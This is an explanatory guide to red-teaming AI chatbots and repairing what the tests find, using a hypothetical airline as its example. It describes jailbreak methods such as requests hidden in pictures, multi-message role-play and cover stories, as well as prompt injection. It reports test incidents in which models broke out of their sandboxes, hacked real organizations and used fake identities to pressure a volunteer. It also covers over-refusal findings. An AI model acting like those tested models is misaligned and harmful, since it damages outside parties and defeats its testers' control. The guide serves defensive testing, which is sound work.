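Microsoft's experience suggests that testers should start with little access. Some attack methods use a model's internal numbers to calculate an effective input, but most commercial systems don't give outsiders those numbers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work just as well, and sometimes better. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a detector of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Their creators had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. The airline could therefore begin with testers who have only a customer account, and give others the internal documents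 later. Somebody on the team needs to see the payment records from the start, because the chat window doesn't show whether a refund has left the account.

The testers also need legal permission. In many countries, including the United States and Britain, it is a crime to enter a computer system without authorization. The airline can authorize tests of its own systems, but it has to get consent from the payment company and the firm that hosts the model or leave their systems out. Written permission should name the systems, dates and actions allowed, and the person to call if something goes wrong.

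After two outside tests of its models went beyond their limits in 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, internet access, isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping. For example, the airline might require a tester who reaches a real passenger's data to stop at once, keep no copy and report it the same day.

### Agreeing what counts as a violation

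Two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers and other clients, tries to prevent this by writing a list of what to test and a set of scoring rules before testing starts. Its list for hacking covers eight kinds of ability an attacker might want, such as data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

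The polite request for an exception, which most of Devanathan and colleagues' support agents granted, is a difficult case for the airline. If the airline lets its staff make small goodwill payments and wants the chatbot to do the same, a $20 voucher isn't a violation, but a full refund probably is. The airline should draw this line before the exercise, because afterwards the developers will be tempted to call every payment goodwill and the red team to call every payment a breach.

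When possible, the airline should define a violation as an event in its systems, such as a payment that the rules don't allow. Some violations are harder to define, such as a reply that makes a grieving passenger feel worse, so reviewers need examples of good and bad replies.

Scale also counts it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. Most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students and defenders, and refusing them offers little protection because an attacker can switch to a freely available model that answers. Scale's testers write each topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. For the airline, the four messages might be:

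1. How do I change the email address on my booking?
2. Please change the email address on my booking.
3. Please change it on my mother's booking.
4. I want to see where my ex-husband is flying.

The chatbot should answer the first, check the passenger's identity before acting on the second, ask for the mother's consent to the third, and refuse the fourth. If it refuses all four, nobody's data is at risk, but the first two passengers have to phone instead. Other testers have also begun to score both kinds of failure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

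### Probing broadly, then going deep

Testers first try many approaches briefly. If the airline is testing for four harms and there are five ways to reach the chatbot (short messages, long conversations, photos, attached documents, and notes in a booking), ten attempts at each combination make 200 conversations. Programs can run many of these.

A weakness may exist in only one of these routes. Microsoft's team tested a model that takes both text and pictures. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal acts, but often complied when the testers put the request into a picture. The airline's chatbot accepts photos of damaged suitcases, so a red team that used only typed requests could miss the same problem.

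Broad probing can also show where risks are lower. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models received safety training only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team doesn't assume the same is true for languages with less training text.

When the team finds a weakness, some of the testers investigate how much harm it could cause. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a tester another passenger's flight after she types only a booking number. She needs to find out whether this works for every booking and whether a stranger could guess the numbers. Then she asks the chatbot to change the contact address and tries to collect a refund at the new one, to see whether a small leak of information could lead to theft.

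In one Microsoft operation, testers learned the names of a system's internal functions, got the system to write a program that used them, and ran the program to extract private user data. Testing single messages would not have found the whole chain. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has testers try individual prompts first and then attack the entire system.

Red teams sometimes find flaws outside the model. In another Microsoft case, a service that used AI to process video relied on an outdated video-handling component, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The fix was to update the component and cut its network access. This type of flaw is well known in ordinary software, and testers who sent only prompts would probably have missed it.

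A team that spends all its time investigating its first discovery in depth will leave most of its list untouched, so it helps to decide at the start how much time to reserve for broad probing.

### Recording steps that others can repeat

Developers need to be able to reproduce a failure. In ordinary software, a list of steps is usually enough, but a chatbot may refuse a request once and grant the same request later. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that after one harmful reply, testers often don't know how likely it is to recur, why it happened or which similar messages would also cause one.

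The airline's testers should therefore save the whole conversation, any photos, the date, the versions of the model and filter, the filter's score, and every change in the booking system. A colleague who wasn't there should then try to reproduce the failure from these records alone.

Red teams should also report how often a problem occurs. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts that didn't state anyone's gender, sent each one 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating the prompts helps distinguish a pattern, such as a male boss and a female secretary in most of the 50 pictures, from a single chance result.

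How often an attack works also matters when developers check a repair. If an attack worked in 4 of 50 tries, or 8%, it would fail ten times in a row about 43% of the time even if the repair had no effect, so ten failures are weak evidence that the repair worked. It would fail fifty times in a row less than 2% of the time.

### Rating severity

Scale gives every conversation two scores, one for what the user asked for and one for "capability uplift", which is how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Graders score the request before they read the reply, because a request looks more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one. They judge uplift by what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, whereas one who receives an explanation must also write the code.

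Graders score the conversation as a whole because an attacker may split a job into parts that each look harmless. They also disregard cover stories and score what the user asks for. Cover stories can mislead the models themselves. In an example from *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), three leading models refused a request but complied when the same request had a different introduction.

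The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. When a request is clearly harmful, even a little help counts as a failure. For example, if a model writes a working scanner (a program that looks for weak points), the finding is medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if they named a target.

The airline could rate answers about its identity checks in the same way. The ratings here are invented.

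| Request | Chatbot refuses | Chatbot explains what the check is | Chatbot explains how to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the writer's own booking | Medium | No failure | Medium |
| Doesn't say whose booking | Medium | No failure | High |
| About a named stranger's booking | No failure | High | Critical |

This works for information but not for actions. If the chatbot changes a contact address without checking the person's identity, the finding is critical even when the tester asked about "my booking", because a thief would say the same. The airline should also consider how often an attack works and how many passengers it could affect.

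The uplift score is a grader's judgement, and it may overstate the harm when the same help is easy to find elsewhere. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as what a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. By that definition, a model adds little by providing a scanner that anyone can download, even if the user only has to choose a target. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to measure uplift in studies with people, which would be more accurate but too slow for rating each finding.

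In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written hacking prompts. A language model judged the replies, counting a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

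These figures cover only part of what Scale recommends testing. Each prompt was a single message, so the test didn't cover harmful tasks split over several messages. It also measured only misuse, so the figures don't show whether the two best models also refuse requests from defenders.

### OWASP's eight phases

In October 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a general method, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase as it stood in the July 2026 draft. The table adds what each phase might involve at the airline.

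| Phase | What the testers do | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set goals, choose people, agree on rules | Pick the four harms and get permission |
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the design and defences | Guess from its refusals which model the chatbot uses |
| Attack surface mapping | List every point where someone can influence the system | Include photos and booking notes |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Try to get an undeserved refund |
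| Persistence | See whether an attack outlasts the conversation or gains more control | Check whether a planted note affects later customers |
| Impact assessment | Measure the damage and rate it | Count the bookings a thief could reach |
| Reporting | Give results that others can reproduce | Report success rates and false alarms |
| Remediation | Turn attacks into alerts and regression tests | Pass each case to the blue team |

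The manual differs most obviously from Microsoft's approach in leaving impact until the sixth phase. The two still overlap, because the manual's planning phase sets goals and Microsoft's testers also have to find out what damage an attack does. But a team with a vague goal, such as "test the chatbot's security", may not learn until the sixth phase that its findings hardly matter. The airline can avoid this by writing the four harms into the plan.

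The persistence phase is a useful addition for any chatbot that keeps notes between conversations. Microsoft's five headings don't list it separately, and a tester who starts every conversation afresh may not think to check for it. The phases as NeuralTrust describes them are mostly about attackers, though, so the airline itself would have to add the grieving passenger and the lone child. The manual also covers repair in more detail than Microsoft's red team, which only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams.

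### When a test reaches the real world

In 2026, several AI developers found that their models had broken into real systems during tests of hacking skill. In these tests, a model typically has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The testers had reduced or switched off the safeguards used in the public versions to measure what the models could do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three outside organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs searched. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment, which belonged to an outside testing company called Irregular, connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth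 incident that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Other developers had the same problem at Irregular. OpenAI says that a model attacked a real website during testing there. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. In tests of all three developers' models, an invented target happened to share its name with a real company or website. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

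In another case, the testers allowed internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, which wanted the models to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

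OpenAI's own tests led to the most extensive break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they exploited software flaws to reach it. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they obtained a limited amount of private data.

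Anthropic at first called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. If so, correcting the configuration isn't enough, and the test environment has to contain the model even when it behaves badly.

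### Isolating the test

Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow certain rules. By default, the model runs in a sealed environment without internet access, and the testers check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. They also have the model try to break out, under close supervision, before the real test begins. During the test, a monitor alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes beyond what the test allows.

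Another rule is to confirm that the task has a solution. In the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. UK AISI also found that faulty prompts had made some tasks look impossible within the rules, but some models broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

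Anthropic also wants limits in prompts written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because a statement of fact may be false. Models that had been told they were offline often thought the real systems they had reached were part of the simulation. Clear instructions don't replace a sealed environment, though. UK AISI's prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but it gave no rules for using the internet.

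The airline's exercise is much less dangerous than testing a hacking agent with its safeguards turned off, but the airline's chatbot can still send emails and pay out money. The testers should use a copy of the booking system with invented passengers, email addresses that the airline controls, and no connection to real payments. Before each session, someone should try to make a payment and confirm that it fails.

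A copy may differ from the live system in ways that matter, so the airline could finish with a few checks on the live chatbot, using its own staff's bookings and refunds of a few dollars.

### Looking after the testers

Red-teaming can also harm the testers. A person who checks how a chatbot handles abuse or self-harm may spend days reading disturbing text that most users never see. Bullwinkel and colleagues say red teams need mental health resources and procedures that let people step away. They don't report how often their testers needed help or which kinds of support worked.

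At the airline, testers may find playing the grieving passenger the hardest job. They should know beforehand what the conversations will involve, take turns, and be able to swap tasks without giving a reason, since a manager may not know who has recently lost a parent.

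## How does one team fix what the other breaks?

The red team gives the blue team a report listing failures and the steps to reproduce them. The blue team repairs the system, and the red team attacks the repaired version. They repeat this break-and-fix cycle until the remaining failures are rare or mild enough to accept. One finding might be that a tester played a passenger with no right to a refund, politely asked the airline's chatbot for an exception, and got $400.

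### From finding to repair

The blue team first repeats the conversation 50 times on a copy of the system, and the chatbot pays in 30 of them. The repair has to lower this 60% rate.

Next, the team looks for the cause by checking one part at a time. The content filter correctly gave the message a low score, since it is a polite request with nothing harmful in it. The team then asks the chatbot directly whether this passenger qualifies for a refund, and it correctly answers no in 49 of 50 tries. So the chatbot can apply the rule, but nothing makes it do so before it issues a refund, and rewriting the policy would not fix that.

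| Repair | At the airline | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Train the chatbot on examples of refunds to grant and refuse | May change its answers to other passengers |
| Filter | Flag messages that ask for an exception | Blocks people with a good reason to ask |
| Product change | Make the booking system check the rules before it releases money | Covers only rules that a program can check |
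| Limit on use | Have an employee approve every refund over $50 | Slower service and extra work for staff |

The airline can introduce the limit the same day and lift it once the product change is ready. The check in the booking system is the best permanent repair here because it applies to the payment, however the passenger words the request. If the failure is something the chatbot writes, such as a cruel joke to a widow, there is no payment to check, so the team has to rely mostly on retraining or a filter.

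### Why blocking the exact message is not a repair

The quickest fix would be to block the tester's exact message. The chatbot would then pass a rerun of the failed test, but it could still fail when a passenger words the request differently.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats this problem mathematically. It groups attacks into "patch regions", families of attacks that a single repair can stop because they exploit the same mechanism. Suppose a system needs m separate repairs, and each search by the red team is equally likely to turn up any of the m problems. The average number of searches before the team has found them all is:

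m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

If the blue team blocks 1,000 wordings one at a time, the process takes about 7,500 searches. If the same wordings belong to ten families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29. Both figures assume that no repair undoes an earlier one, which is a risky assumption when the repair is retraining.

To find out whether a repair covers the whole family, the red team needs variants that the blue team hasn't seen. *Rapid Response* (2024), which studies how to repair a model after seeing only a few attacks, measures how often the known kind of attack still works, how often unseen variants work, and how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests. The airline's red team could write 60 versions of the polite request, with different excuses and lengths, and give the blue team only 20. The results for two possible repairs might look like this (the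 numbers are invented).

| Test | Refunds before repair | After filtering similar wording | After adding a payment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variants the blue team saw | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 variants kept back | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| 100 polite requests for refunds that are due | 96 | 71 | 95 |

Both repairs look perfect in the first row. The filter has learned little more than the 20 examples, and it costs 25 passengers money the airline owes them. Once the blue team has studied the 40 hidden variants, the red team has to write new ones for the next round.

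The blue team then adds the original conversation and its variants to the regression tests. It should also add cases where the customer deserves a refund, because a later change could make the chatbot too strict. Meanwhile, the red team attacks the repair. Since the booking system now checks the length of the delay, a tester might try to get the chatbot to record a longer delay than the real one.

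This renewed attack matters because repairs often fail under it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents to attack and repair ordinary software. In 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, the attacker won 115. In one of those wins, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the new code and later broke in again. The rounds build on one another, so they aren't independent trials. An outsider also can't normally read the airline's repairs, but he can keep trying new requests and learn from the answers.

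*What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Players built defences against prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and attacked one another's. When players changed their defence after a successful attack, the success rate of the same family of attacks against them fell from 52% to 22%. When they deployed no change, the rate was 55%. The same families succeeded about 26% of the time against other players, so the changes seem to have turned unusually weak defences into ordinary ones. Of the players who returned within a week of a successful attack on them, 81% saved a defence, but only 42% tested their own defence against that family of attack.

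### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran the cycle on a content filter and published results for every round. They started with a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Paid online workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the filter marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the filter on them, the Wikipedia comments and all earlier attacks, then began the next round. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original filter and the latest one marked it as safe.

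| Round | Latest filter | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | Retrained once | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | Retrained twice | 1.60 | 18.3% |
| 4, within a conversation | Retrained three times | 2.89 | 76.8% |

Attacks became much harder over the first three rounds, and the attackers changed their methods. Swear words became rarer, while the share of messages containing "not" rose from 5.8% in the first round to 9.8% in the third.

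In the fourth round, the workers continued an existing conversation, and the filter judged only their reply. This made the attack easier again, because a friendly "yes, do it" is cruel if the other person has just asked whether to hurt themselves. The two figures for this round are inconsistent, since two tries per point should give a score of about 4.7 if 76.8% of messages got past, but both show that the attack became easier. More training data alone would have been a poor fix. A new version trained on these attacks had an F1 of 59.0 when it saw only the reply and 66.4 when it also saw the earlier messages, marked as separate from the reply.

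The team also tested each filter on attacks that it had kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Filter | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Retrained once | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 | 81.3 |
| Retrained twice | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 | 78.9 |
| Retrained three times | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 78.0 |

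The zeros are by design, because the workers' messages counted only if they fooled those filters. The 32.1 means that the filter from the first repair caught some of the messages that fooled the filter from the second. Retraining had therefore turned some right answers into wrong ones, a kind of loss that regression tests are designed to detect.

The repairs also caused more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, the filter's detection rate rose from 81.5% to 86.1% over the three rounds, but the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. By these figures, the final filter flagged nearly two and a half times as many harmless comments as the original.

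### Microsoft's cycle for the Phi-3 models

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for a family of language models. The developers prepared safety data, trained the model on it, and used standard tests to choose which versions a separate red team would attack. They then used the red team's findings to decide what went into the next batch of data. The red team played both an ordinary user who asks for harmful content directly and a more skilled one who uses known jailbreaks, in single messages and in longer conversations.

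After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft compares only the start and the end, so we can't tell how much each round contributed. The starting model also lacked this safety training, so the 75% includes the effect of ordinary safety data that wasn't based on the red team's findings. Because those findings shaped the training, the test prompts may have resembled the training data more than a new attacker's would.

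The finished models refused many harmless requests. XSTest is a public collection of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful requests but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. For Phi-3-medium, the figures were 79.0% and 12.4%. Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, refusing 81.5% of the harmful requests and 2.4% of the harmless ones.

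Some failures also persisted in the next generation. In 2024, the red team could still get harmful text from a Phi-3.5 model by role-playing over several messages, in all four languages it tried.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so researchers have automated the cycle. One language model, the attacker, rewrites requests to get them past a second model, the defender. The defender answers, and a judge, usually another model, scores the answer. The researchers then train both sides by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scored well more likely. If every request were harmful, the defender could score well by refusing everything. To prevent this, in most of these systems the attacker also makes harmless requests look suspicious, and the defender loses points if it refuses them.

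Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model as both attacker and defender and compared this with the more usual method of training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Before this training, disguised harmful requests succeeded 74.2% of the time against a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Training on fixed attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and training against an attacker that kept learning lowered it to 37.2%. The attacker's tactics also varied more when the defender learned too, with no tactic accounting for more than 30% of attacks, compared with 86.3% for a single tactic against a fixed defender.

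In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks is itself unsafe, and safety training may teach it to refuse to write them. They trained two separate models instead. They also changed the attacker's reward, because an attacker rewarded whenever the defender does badly can win by making it produce gibberish. Their attacker is rewarded only when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

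The attacks used in training strongly affect what the defender learns. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker no examples of known jailbreaks, so it had to find its own. They tested the defender on five kinds of attack not seen in training, and the average harm score fell by 43.2%. When they repeated the training with attacks from one known method, the score fell by only 28.6%, mostly because the defender did worse against other methods.

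Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, concentrate on a different weakness. As the attacker moves on to new tricks, the defender may forget how to handle the old ones. They therefore keep past attacks in a pool, mix some of them into each round of training, and estimate how dangerous each one still is:

estimated success rate = (1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + failures)

An attack that works for the first time gets an estimate of 2/3. If it then fails twice, its estimate falls to about 0.4, and the team removes it from the pool. One failure isn't enough to remove it, since the defender may have been lucky. The team also gives old results less weight each round, because the defender keeps changing. A company could use the same estimate to decide which regression tests to run most often, but it shouldn't delete the tests it runs less often, because a later change may bring an old failure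 back.

Three of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same types of request, and the fourth used it in one of its tests. The table gives results before and after training. The studies used different judges, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
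| Liu and colleagues | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | 65.9% → 11.8% | 99.2% → 96.0% | 90.8% → 89.4% |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | 44.4% after training |

All three methods in the upper rows made the model much safer, but they differed in how many harmless requests it refused afterward. Paulus and colleagues' defender refused about 30% of the disguised harmless requests, although it did slightly better on XSTest than before. Small details of the training can matter as much as the general method. When Liu and colleagues left out the private reasoning that their model writes before answering, it answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests.

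A test that used only ordinary requests would have missed the result in the last row. Markasserithodi and colleagues' defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, yet it answered fewer than half of the harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. It answered only 8% of those set in a safe context such as a game or a story, apparently because it had learned to refuse fiction after the attacker learned to hide harmful requests there. Its score for general conversation also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. A team that checks for needless refusals should therefore include harmless messages that look like the attacks it has just trained against. For the airline, these are polite pleas from passengers who deserve a refund.

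Attacks spread over several messages remain a problem for these methods, as they were for Phi-3.5. A defender's results against the attacker it trained with are also a poor guide to how it will do against other attackers. Yu and colleagues' attacker succeeded no more than 3.4% of the time against the defender from the same round of training. But when they let a different attacker try ten strategies over several messages, it got a harmful answer to 79.1% of requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

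The two models can also cooperate. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), the second model suggests changes to the first one's answers, and its reward depends on how much the answers improve. This reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

### Separate teams or a joint one?

Companies face a similar choice about whether to separate the people who test a model from those who fix it. The main argument for separate teams is that testers who don't benefit when a product passes have less reason to go easy on it. This is the idea behind Microsoft's rule that the red team finds problems and product teams fix them, and behind what bank supervisors call "effective challenge". Separate testers may also look for different problems. For Phi-3, the red team chose its harm categories from the company's general standard, and these didn't always match the categories in the training data, so it could find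 harms the training team had left out.

In a joint team, often called a purple team, attackers and defenders work side by side. A tester can show a developer the undeserved refund as it happens, and the developer can look up the cause at once instead of waiting for a report. *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense* (2023) argues more generally that feedback between the teams helps a company understand its weaknesses and respond to attacks. Joint work may also prevent bad feeling. When a red team in effect grades the defenders, this often leads to blame, distrust and low morale, according to earlier research cited in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025).

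Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. At several of their workplaces, the attacking and fixing roles had already merged. One safety researcher planned attacks, carried them out, wrote the report and suggested repairs. An engineer who tested a fashion app said colleagues each attacked a different part and then worked out together how to fix it.

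According to one interviewee, red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and so become less creative, which is a reason to keep the teams apart. Another interviewee's manager told testers not to bother with attacks already published online, because the engineers would have fixed them. That isn't a safe assumption, and a regression test would check it with little effort.

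But outside testers faced pressure too. Two interviewees worked for firms that test other companies' systems. One had helped attack weather-forecasting software and found that his team could pause the sensors connected to it. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he told the interviewers. In a separate case, the other tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

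Late testing probably made such conflicts worse. Ren and colleagues counted 11 interviewees whose red-teaming started after the software was built and four who said it came just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem can require expensive rework and delay the launch. This pressure remained even when the teams worked together. The engineer at the fashion app said that early results had fallen short of the standard for Apple's app store, and that colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

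These interviews show that such things happen, but not how often. The researchers recruited 17 people through social networks and then through those people's contacts. All of them worked in China, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Five were university researchers, and only two were women. The stories about angry leaders come from the testers alone. The study didn't measure how many failures separate and joint teams found or repaired, so it doesn't show which arrangement works better.

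The testers' authority seems to matter more than their place on the organization chart. The airline can have its testers plan and carry out attacks on their own, then work with the developers to find the cause of any failure. The testers should keep to themselves the attack variants that the developers haven't seen, and they should decide whether the repair has passed.

### Owners, deadlines and the power to stop a release

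Each finding needs one named owner who controls the part that failed. The defenders of the weather software couldn't repair a flaw in its design, so giving them the finding would have achieved nothing. At the airline, the finding about the undeserved refund should go to the manager in charge of the booking system, because the repair is a check on payments. The chatbot's developers would probably try to solve the problem by retraining the chatbot. The owner reports when the repair is ready, but only the red team can close the finding.

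The deadline for a fix should depend on how much damage an attacker can do before then. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes the speed of repair in the test. In its example, the developer repairs newly found weaknesses every 24 hours, or sooner if a tester has got answers to as many harmful requests as a real attacker could use in a day. If a thief could collect 20 refunds of $400 in a day, each day's delay could cost the airline $8,000 per thief. The limit on refunds should therefore start within hours. The payment check can take a few weeks, and the limit stays if the owner misses that deadline.

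Somebody also has to be able to stop a release. In the weather case, the leaders could stop the attacks, but the testers apparently couldn't stop the product. The airline should give this power to someone who doesn't report to the head of the chatbot project and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. Before testing starts, they should agree in writing which failures will block the launch, such as any undeserved payment above $50. A senior executive may overrule the decision, but should have to sign a statement that names the failure and accepts the risk.

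This power is easier to use early. If the red team attacks a first version of the payment system before the developers build the rest of the chatbot around it, adding a check might take a few days and not delay the launch.

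## Should people, programs or crowds do the attacking?

Besides having its own employees attack the chatbot, the airline can hire outside specialists, run an automated tool, or pay the public to attack it through a competition or a bounty (an offer of money for each serious flaw). Programs now find more attacks than people do once somebody has defined the failure to look for. People still have to decide which failures matter and check the programs' results.

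| Source of attacks | Finds | Tends to miss | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | Failures that depend on the company's own rules and systems | Whatever everyone at the company takes for granted | Salaries and weeks of work | Low, unless testers save every step |
| Outside specialists | Attacks that need knowledge of a field or a language | Weaknesses in parts they can't access | A fee for each project | Fair, if they follow a written method |
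| Automated tools | Many variants of known attacks | Harms that the tool's judge can't recognize | Computing time, and staff to check the results | High for fixed prompts, lower for tools that search |
| Competitions and bounties | Tricks that nobody at the company would think of | Failures that earn no prize | Prizes, judging and a safe copy of the system | Low, though organizers can rerun winning attacks |

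### Experts inside and outside the company

In-house testers know the refund rules and can check the payment records, so they can tell whether a strange reply leads to a real loss. But they aren't typical passengers, and few of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had used research on real users to decide which harms to test.

Their work is also slow. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Meta had more than 350 people attack its Llama 2-Chat model, who produced about 2,000 prompts. A program that sends 40 messages a minute can send that many in 50 minutes. Two people with the same instructions will also try different things, which makes the exercise hard to repeat. OpenAI addresses this by checking the data from a human campaign and turning it into automated tests for later models.

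Outside specialists can apply one method to several companies' models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A price is useful because a company can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. If finding a way past the airline's chatbot costs $300 and an undeserved refund is worth $400, a thief makes $100 on the first refund.

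### How an automated tool attacks

Most automated attackers work in a loop. At the airline, one round might go like this:

1. A generator, usually a language model, proposes an input. It writes a request for a refund that isn't due and mentions a family emergency.
2. The target answers. The chatbot refuses but offers to look into an exception.
3. A judge scores the result. It gives 4 out of 10, because the chatbot wavered but didn't pay.
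4. The tool keeps the best attempts and shows them to the generator with their scores. The next proposal puts more weight on the emergency.

The judge's score has to show partial progress. If it shows only success or failure, the generator gets no information about which failed attempts came close, and the loop becomes little more than guessing. For this reason, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks that adapt to a defence, used a second model to comment on each attempt and rate it from 1 to 10.

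Some developers also retrain the generator on its successful attacks, so that it starts the next job with better ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, an internal program that attacks the company's own models. GPT-Red tries one prompt after another, drops the attacks that fail and develops the ones that work (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI expects such attackers to improve along with the models they are built from.

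Two free tools, garak and PyRIT, show the difference between working through a list and running a loop. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends garak, which NVIDIA develops, to teams that want to test a model on hardware they already own. The tool mostly sends ready-made prompts, grouped into "probes" by type of attack, and "detectors" check the answers. The airline could run it after every update and compare the failure rates. The comparison is fair because the prompts stay the same, but most of them don't adapt to the chatbot's answers.

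PyRIT, from Microsoft, can run the whole loop, but it takes more work to set up. The tester writes a goal and connects a generator, a target and a judge. The tester can also add "converters" that translate or respell each prompt. Neither tool includes the airline's refund rules, so an employee still has to write the goal and define for the judge what counts as an undeserved payment.

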